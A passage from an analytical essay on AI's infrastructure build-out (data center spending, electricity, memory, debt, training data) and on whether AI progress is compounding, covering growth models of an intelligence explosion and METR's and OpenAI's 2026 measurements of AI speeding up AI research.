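| Profits from search and software | Google's transformer; Microsoft's $1 billion | Later | Moderate to strong |
| Phone chips | AI chips followed phones to new processes after two years | Perhaps six months later | None for AlexNet, moderate since |
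| Photographs and speech from phones | Datasets rarely record the device | Probably little change | Weak |
| Graphics chips from PC games | Failure of earlier neural chips; AlexNet's training time | Several years later, and only at large companies | Strong, but not from the internet, phones or the cloud |
| Backpropagation and convolutional networks | Both in use by 1989 | Impossible in its present form | Strong, but older than all three |

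## Does AI still run on inherited infrastructure, or must it now build its own?

AI reached a billion people over networks that telephone and cable companies had already built, and developers trained the early models on chips and text made for other purposes. Users still reach AI over those networks, but developers have largely outgrown what they inherited. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates for Epoch AI that American investment in AI data centers, including their chips and networking equipment, was about 0.8% of the country's output in the first quarter of 2026. That is a larger share than the country invested in computing infrastructure of every kind between 2015 and 2022, when the average was about 0.7%.

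### What the companies spend

Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expected this spending to rise by another 75% in 2026, which would bring it to about $700 billion. Even the 2025 total is comparable to what the world invests in producing oil and natural gas.

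Four of the biggest spenders have raised their plans since January, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

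The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier and not far below the roughly $250 billion they spent in all of 2024. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

None of the four companies says exactly what share of its spending went to AI. Google told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending in the third quarter was on technical infrastructure for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and only $51 billion of its $79 billion went to its cloud division. If nothing outside that division was for AI, AI accounted for at most 87% of the four companies' spending.

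### Compared with railways, electricity and telecoms

A fair way to compare building booms from different centuries is to divide peak-year spending by national output that year, as Tunguz does in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*. In the estimates below, the figure for Britain comes from FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*, and those for American railroads and telecoms come from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Advisor Perspectives (2025). The electrification figure is from Melius Research, and AIgazine repeats it without explaining how the firm got it. The 2026 forecast is by the research firm TS Lombard, as reported by Roeloffs (2026) in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*.

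| Build-out | Share of national output | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 7% | Investment in the peak year |
| American railroads, 1880s | 6% | Kedrosky's estimate for the peak; Melius agrees |
| American electrification, 1920s | 4% | Melius's estimate, method unknown |
| American telecoms, 1996–2001 | 1% | Kedrosky's estimate for the peak |
| American AI, early 2026 | 0.8% | Spending above the earlier trend |
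| American AI, all of 2026 | 2% | Forecast for AI and data centers |

Advisor Perspectives dates the telecom peak to 2020, which is almost certainly a mistake for 2000. Kedrosky, whom Fortune (2025) also quotes, placed the peak "decades-ago" in the dot-com bubble.

The two AI figures differ mainly because of what they count. Juniewicz extends the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers, counts only spending above that trend as AI, and adds data center construction and an estimate for networking equipment. This leaves out any AI work that companies do within their normal computer budgets. TS Lombard expects $800 billion of spending worldwide in 2026, more than 80% of it in the United States. Apricitas gets a much larger figure, 3.5% of American output, because it includes data centers, computers and all software, but much of that software has nothing to do with AI.

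AI takes 2% of output, about twice the share that telecoms took at their peak, half of electrification's share and a third of the railroads'. According to Roeloffs, TS Lombard thinks AI could overtake the railroads as the biggest infrastructure project in American history, which may be true if size is measured in dollars rather than as a share of output.

### What a boom leaves behind

Between 1844 and 1851, Britain's railways grew from 2,240 to 6,890 miles. Revenue per mile fell by a third, and an index of railway shares lost 64% of its value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors had trustworthy figures at the time showing that demand would be too low. The investors lost money, but Britain kept what Odlyzko calls a "communication network of great utility".

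The telecom boom ended similarly. Companies laid far more optical fiber than they could sell, used only a few percent of it for years, and often went bankrupt. But buried fiber hardly ages, and engineers can send more data through an old cable by replacing the equipment at each end. New owners bought the cables cheaply and later used them for broadband, video and the cloud.

AI data centers may leave less behind, because their most expensive part ages fastest. Google says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest goes on data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Chips usually still work after six years, but they cost more to run than new ones for the same work. If computing power per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, a dollar will buy eleven times as much in six years. If chips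 also keep doing 28% more calculations per unit of energy each year, new ones will do 4.4 times as many on the same electricity. An owner who can't get a bigger power connection would have good reason to replace chips that still work.

The buildings may need expensive changes too. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and expects another fourfold rise by 2027. A hall designed for the servers of 2020 may lack the wiring or cooling for those of 2027. Power lines and substations should keep their value for longer, as the railways did. The boom will also leave behind trained models, but these lose value even faster than the chips because the price of matching an old model falls so quickly.

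### Electricity, memory and local votes

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 the IEA projected that they would use about 1,000 by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is growth of about 16% a year, close to the 17% growth in 2025. The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on governments' current and announced policies (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*).

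The IEA's projections imply that growth in electricity use by data centers specializing in AI will slow markedly. Their use rose by 50% in 2025, but earlier in 2026 the agency expected it to triple by 2030, which is only about 25% a year. It said bottlenecks had made faster growth in the near term less likely. The IEA underestimated solar power for many years, so it may be too cautious here.

Developers would like to build much more. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) cites an IEA count of 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours, most of the increase the IEA projects for all data centers. *Surging data center investment could overwhelm the world's power grids*, from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026), reports that this capacity roughly equals Britain's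 peak demand, and that planned data centers in some of the main growth markets would need more power than the current peak demand there.

The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows from satellite images and permits. But a new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries, according to the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait by building their own gas plants, though only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or construction. An AI data center's demand can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, and the IEA calculates that for reliable power, developers need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses. They also have to queue for turbines, and turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. Transformers are scarce too, according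 to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes this memory as an increasingly binding constraint. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's ordinary computer memory and most of the high-bandwidth kind. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, is another bottleneck, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). More money doesn't always help. Microsoft, for example, cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering computing capacity.

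Data centers also face growing local opposition, whereas OpenAI needed no town's permission to sign up its residents for ChatGPT. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, citing a CNBC count, reports that on November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

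### Human-written text

Developers may also be close to using up the public text they inherited. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that about 300 trillion tokens of it were good enough for training, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for models learning from the same text several times. The researchers expected developers to reach the limit between 2026 and 2032.

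A rough calculation gives a date within that range. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, about an eighth of the estimated stock. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers increase parameters and tokens at the same rate, each grows by √5, or about 2.2-fold, a year. Reaching 300 trillion tokens would then take 2.6 years, until around the end of 2027. Some companies may be closer to using the whole stock, since the leading ones no longer say how much text they use.

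Developers have found ways around the limit since Epoch AI made its estimate. Reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers instead of new web pages, though this suits mathematics and programming better than most subjects. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Models wrote or rewrote more than half of the training tokens for Microsoft's Phi 4.

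Synthetic data can also harm the models trained on it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lose rare material. Researchers later found that developers can mostly prevent this by adding synthetic text to the human text rather than replacing it. But reinforcement learning and synthetic data both take a lot of computing power, so developers who run short of text need even more chips and electricity.

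### Debt and demand

For many years, the biggest technology companies could pay for their data centers out of their earnings. In the year to September 2026, the four companies Fitzgerald follows had $62 billion left after running costs and capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in.

The largest cloud companies are borrowing to help pay for AI infrastructure. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that this was adding to the risks in the financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses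 the money to buy its chips, so the chipmaker funds part of its own sales. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes "shadow borrowing", in which obligations much like debt stay largely off the technology companies' balance sheets.

Economists at the BIS differ on how dangerous this is. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, judged the risks moderate, provided that AI companies meet investors' high expectations for their earnings. Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul was gloomier in July, writing that "The larger the boom, the deeper the eventual bust" (PYMNTS, *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*). Rungcharoenkitkul compares AI with American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and the dot-com boom (Central Banking, *Race for investment could turn AI boom into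 bust*), all of which ended in recession, according to Fortune (2026). But Britain also had an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, in which investors committed more than 8% of a year's output. Share prices collapsed and then recovered, and investors eventually earned better returns than the market as a whole.

Demand for AI is the best reason to expect the spending to pay off. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes it as "hot" in the October results, and Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The IEA notes that major AI developers reported a fivefold rise in revenue over a year, while the big companies' capital spending was rising by about 75%. During the railway mania, by contrast, the length of line tripled between 1844 and 1851 while total revenue only doubled.

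However, AI revenue is still small compared with the spending. If the other three companies divide their spending as Google does, about $475 billion of the four companies' 2026 total will go on equipment that lasts six years. That equipment will lose about $80 billion of its value each year, and next year's purchases will add to that cost. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in $100 billion a year. The cloud companies also earn money from AI in other ways, such as using it to sell advertising, but AI revenue will have to keep growing quickly for several years to cover these costs.

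Epoch AI examined Anthropic's expansion in August and concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. Electricity and memory seem to be tighter limits for now. Financing could quickly become a tighter limit if share prices fell, because companies now rely on outside investors for much of the money.

### How far past growth rates can continue

Some of AI's past growth came from taking a larger share of existing supply. A buyer that starts with 1% of the world's memory chips can double its purchases six times, to 64%, before anyone has to build a new factory. After that, it can't double them again unless total supply grows.

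Spending has a similar limit. If the four companies' spending kept rising by 75% a year, it would reach $2.2 trillion in 2028, or about 7% of current American output, the share that Britain spent on railways at their peak. By 2030 it would be $6.8 trillion, more than a fifth of that output. Some of the money goes abroad, so the share spent in America would be a bit lower. Growth in spending will almost certainly have to slow before then, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

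The IEA's electricity projections also imply slower growth in computing. If AI data centers use 25% more electricity each year and chips become 28% more efficient, the number of calculations can grow only about 1.6-fold a year, whereas the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. The largest sites can outpace the total for a while by taking a bigger share of it, and the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 calculations would be feasible by 2030. That allows the computing used in the largest training runs to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, compared with fivefold a year since 2020.

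How fast people can adopt AI depends on what they want it to do. The IEA estimates that answering all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centers use now. Chatbots can therefore keep spreading over existing networks without much new construction. But tasks that involve reasoning, video or agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy. If each request took a thousand times as much, the same number of requests would need up to 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, eight times what all data centers used in 2025.

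That calculation assumes today's efficiency, but the IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If that continued, about a year of improvement would bring the 4,000 terawatt-hours below what data centers use now. Past growth rates for chips, electricity and spending are therefore poor guides to the next few years, but slower construction wouldn't necessarily slow AI's progress by the same amount.

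## Do growing inputs explain the progress, or does each advance make the next one easier?

The effect of slower construction on AI depends on where AI's progress comes from. If models improve because developers use more computing power each year, progress should slow when that growth slows. If better models make it easier to build the next ones, progress could continue, or even speed up, on existing hardware. People use "compounding" to describe both of these, and also the way new technologies build on earlier ones.

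### New technologies from old ones

The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that every technology is a combination of earlier ones. He and Wolfgang Polak had tried out a version of this idea in 2006 with a computer program that started with one simple logic gate, joined components at random, and kept any circuit that performed a function from a list of useful ones. It eventually built fairly complicated circuits, such as one that adds eight-bit numbers, but only when the list also included simpler functions whose circuits could serve as building blocks.

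Martin Weitzman turned the idea into a theory of economic growth in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs to try. If a fixed share of the pairs produced useful new ideas, growth would speed up without limit. But testing each pair takes time and money. In Weitzman's model, there are eventually far more promising combinations than people can afford to develop, and growth then depends on how much of their income they invest.

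Both theories give a reason to expect later technology waves to start faster. An inventor today can combine a new idea with computers, phones and the internet, which few people could do in 1980. But people working on batteries or gene editing can do the same, so this doesn't explain why AI in particular should improve quickly. AI would be a special case if it took over testing the combinations, which is the expensive step in Weitzman's model. Growth would then feed itself, but showing that this is happening would take separate evidence.

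### What bigger budgets can explain

Meeker and colleagues report that the compute used for training grows 4.6-fold a year, and that better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective each year. Researchers multiply the two rates to get the growth in "effective compute", which on these figures is about 14-fold a year. (The compute figure already includes growth in data.) *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from nearly the same rates. It includes a further threefold gain from improvements after the main training run, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic, to get more than 30-fold a year.

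These rates are enormous, but multiplying steady growth rates only gives another steady growth rate. Most of the growth in compute comes from rising budgets. If a company kept its training budget constant, cheaper computing would raise its compute only about 1.4-fold a year, not fivefold. Budgets for improving algorithms have grown too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

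Growing inputs may be enough to explain the recent rise in test scores. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points when its training compute grows tenfold. If compute grows fivefold each year, that should add about 10 points a year, and a threefold annual gain in efficiency should add another 7. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, which is less than the predicted 17, so the rise can be explained without assuming that each advance makes the next one easier.

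This calculation is rough, and it doesn't fit the earlier period. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, less than the growth in compute alone would predict. The 6.5 figure comes from comparing different models, and those with more compute also tend to be newer and better designed, so it probably includes some gains that compute didn't cause.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. OpenAI released GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b five years apart and used about the same training compute for each, but the newer model does much better on the MMLU exam questions. According to Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, this implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

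Other estimates vary widely. The most widely used one, from 2024, is threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues got fivefold, with a range of two- to tenfold, when they used Meta's first LLaMA models as the reference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold for matching a performance level that an earlier model had reached. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay is tenfold, with an 80% range of two- to 50-fold.

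One reason for the spread is that researchers often have only a few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, the total would be an absurd 244 million-fold. Catching up can also be much easier than leading. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute, but this was possible only because BERT had already been trained.

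It is also unclear how much of the measured gain comes from new ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to do equally well. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training only about eight times as efficient. The 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain over the same eleven years.

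Most of the difference seems to come from scale. Some new methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a larger factor in larger models, so large laboratories gain more from them than small ones. For the change from LSTMs to transformers, this factor rose from 8 to 29 within the range of the experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to 352 for the larger models of 2023. In 2022, developers also learned that they had been making models too big for the amount of text they trained them on, and correcting this saved more compute in larger models. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at 3,360-fold. At small scale, the total is under 100-fold.

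If this is right, much of what researchers measure as progress in algorithms comes from using two good ideas with ever more compute. The measured rate of progress then depends on the older model used for comparison. Even if nobody invents anything, efficiency relative to an LSTM keeps growing by 63% a year as models get bigger, while efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer doesn't grow at all.

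The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolations over about five orders of magnitude. They also exclude reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern: developers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have found different methods.

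Better training data may be just as important. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. According to the Epoch AI essay, capabilities improved in the year before its publication without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The role of data matters for whether AI progress feeds itself, because AI can write and filter training data without waiting for a new data center.

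### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = c · L^a · A^b

A is the level of technology, which here can stand for algorithmic efficiency, and L is research effort. The exponent a is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b describes how past progress affects new progress. Better tools make it higher, and it is lower if researchers have already found the easy improvements. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

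growth rate = c · L^a · A^(b − 1)

If b is below 1, growth slows as technology advances unless research effort keeps rising. To maintain a growth rate g, effort has to grow at g(1 − b)/a. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, that is 1.2g, so each doubling of A takes 2.3 times as much effort as the one before.

Now suppose that AI does the research and supplies effort in proportion to A^m. If algorithms that are twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, m is 1. If each of them also becomes a better researcher, m is higher. The equation becomes

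dA/dt = c′ · A^(am + b)

and growth speeds up by itself if am + b is greater than 1. The table shows how long successive doublings take with the same values of a and b, if the first one takes a year.

| m | am + b | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed number of human researchers) | 0.40 | 12 months | 18 months | 5 years | 42 years |
| 1 | 0.90 | 12 months | 13 months | 16 months | 22 months |
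| 1.5 | 1.15 | 12 months | 11 months | 8 months | 5 months |

With m = 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, but so gradually that it would look like steady exponential growth for years. Progress speeds up only if m is above 1.2. With m = 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that A becomes infinite after about ten years. Physical limits would prevent that in practice, but A could grow a great deal before reaching them.

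Automating AI research isn't enough to make progress accelerate indefinitely. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion doesn't follow if new ideas become harder to find at a fast enough rate.

### Are AI's returns to research high enough?

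Ideas seem to get harder to find in most fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Moore's law is therefore an example of steady exponential progress that depended on exponential growth in effort.

The important number for self-feeding growth is a/(1 − b), which economists call the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. If m = 1, progress accelerates when the returns are above 1. For chips they were about 5, since transistor counts doubled around 20 times in four decades while research effort doubled about four times. But high returns lead to explosive growth only if the technology can do the research itself, and faster chips did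 little of the research needed to design better ones.

AI might be able to, but its returns seem to be lower. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated returns of 0.83 for computer chess programs, the same as in the example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists this estimate, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12, alongside estimates from 1.2 for computer vision to 1.89 for language models. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, concludes in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback would be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

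The estimated returns depend on how research effort is measured. *Efficiency vs Capability* divides annual efficiency growth of 0.92 by annual staff growth of 0.86, both in natural logarithms, to get returns of 1.07. Compute for experiments has grown faster, roughly threefold a year, or 1.1 in the same units. Measuring effort by compute instead would lower the returns to 0.84. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* corrects more fully for compute, which cuts the returns by about two-thirds, to below 1.

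*Efficiency vs Capability* also shows two ways that AI progress could fall short of an explosion. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do some research tasks, research has to wait for people to do them. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to do more and more work. The second problem looks more likely. Given certain assumptions about how long research tasks take, each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, which is easily fast enough to avoid the first problem. Efficiency and capability both improve fast enough in 49% of the paper's simulations, though the paper warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion.

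Cunningham and colleagues use a different test, in which progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The 15% figure assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so the returns to research effort are 1. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% per point since early 2025. That is below the threshold, even though the engineers probably overestimated the gain.

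But this conclusion depends heavily on the threefold figure. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is the guess in the Epoch AI essay, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the engineers' estimate. If it grows only 1.6-fold, the threshold rises to about 36%. We can't yet tell from the evidence which rate is right, and none of these calculations fully allows for the possibility that efficiency gains depend on growing compute.

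### Is compute for experiments a bottleneck?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests take a lot of compute. With a fixed number of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting. In a common economic model, the pace of research is

pace = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is compute and L is the work of researchers, human or artificial. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, and progress can't go beyond a certain speed no matter how many researchers there are. The table shows this limit as a multiple of today's pace, with compute fixed at today's level.

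| ρ | Fastest possible pace |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI have pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, the feedback would soon reach a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Studies of manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter, and cover much smaller changes than a sudden supply of millions of AI researchers. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would hardly matter in the early stages.

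Skeptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are really informative, because many ideas work in small models and fail in big ones. Forethought objects that progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though such experiments have become scarcer because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is a good argument against the strongest version of the bottleneck claim. But companies' staff and total compute also grew very quickly in those years, so the record doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

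*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests whether compute can replace researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, so the paper looks at how far each company shifted from people to chips. It measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if chips can readily replace people and below 1 if each needs the other. The basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58. A version that allowed for experiments growing along with the leading models gave −0.10, which is effectively zero.

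Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company's research compute was a constant third of its training compute. But their calculations show that the conditions for an explosion depend heavily on whether compute and researchers can replace each other. If they can, an explosion requires a + b to be greater than 1, which is possible. If they can't, b alone has to be greater than 1, which would mean that a fixed team of human researchers was already speeding up without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

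The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year. The Epoch AI essay predicts strong bottlenecks, but still gives about a 15% chance of that much software progress in a year.

Progress may also be limited by how much research can be done in parallel, which the growth equation leaves out. The equation allows any rate of progress if L is large enough, but Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and that researchers who don't coordinate repeat each other's work. AI agents doing research can share notes and code instantly, which should help. But if ways of dividing up the work improve too slowly,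 automation could make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop being useful.

A shortage of compute would also matter less if AI earned the money to buy more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this financial loop to the one in which better AI speeds up AI research. In one simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. New chips and power plants take time to build, so the financial loop is slower than one that runs through software alone. It is also still weak, because outside investors provide much of the money that AI companies spend.

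## Is AI now speeding up AI research?

Theories of an intelligence explosion assume that AI does a growing share of AI research. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how far this has gone, and evaluators from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the effect. AI is almost certainly speeding up parts of the work. The evidence that it has doubled the pace of progress is weaker, and the best of that evidence isn't public.

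### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They didn't try the unreleased models.

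Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR writes that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety research and making models more capable.

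Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of their evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
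| Same data, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. To explain the 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

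METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.3 times as fast. METR thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

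Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. With this much uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because the policy sets its threshold at two,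 and it shows little about the pace of research.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to Infobae's report on a securities filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

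In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is hard to tell what "led" means in practice. In a more concrete test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a real research task, but it is unusually easy to measure because a computer can time the result.

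In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of activity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

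The second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on November 18. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents' work in a day.

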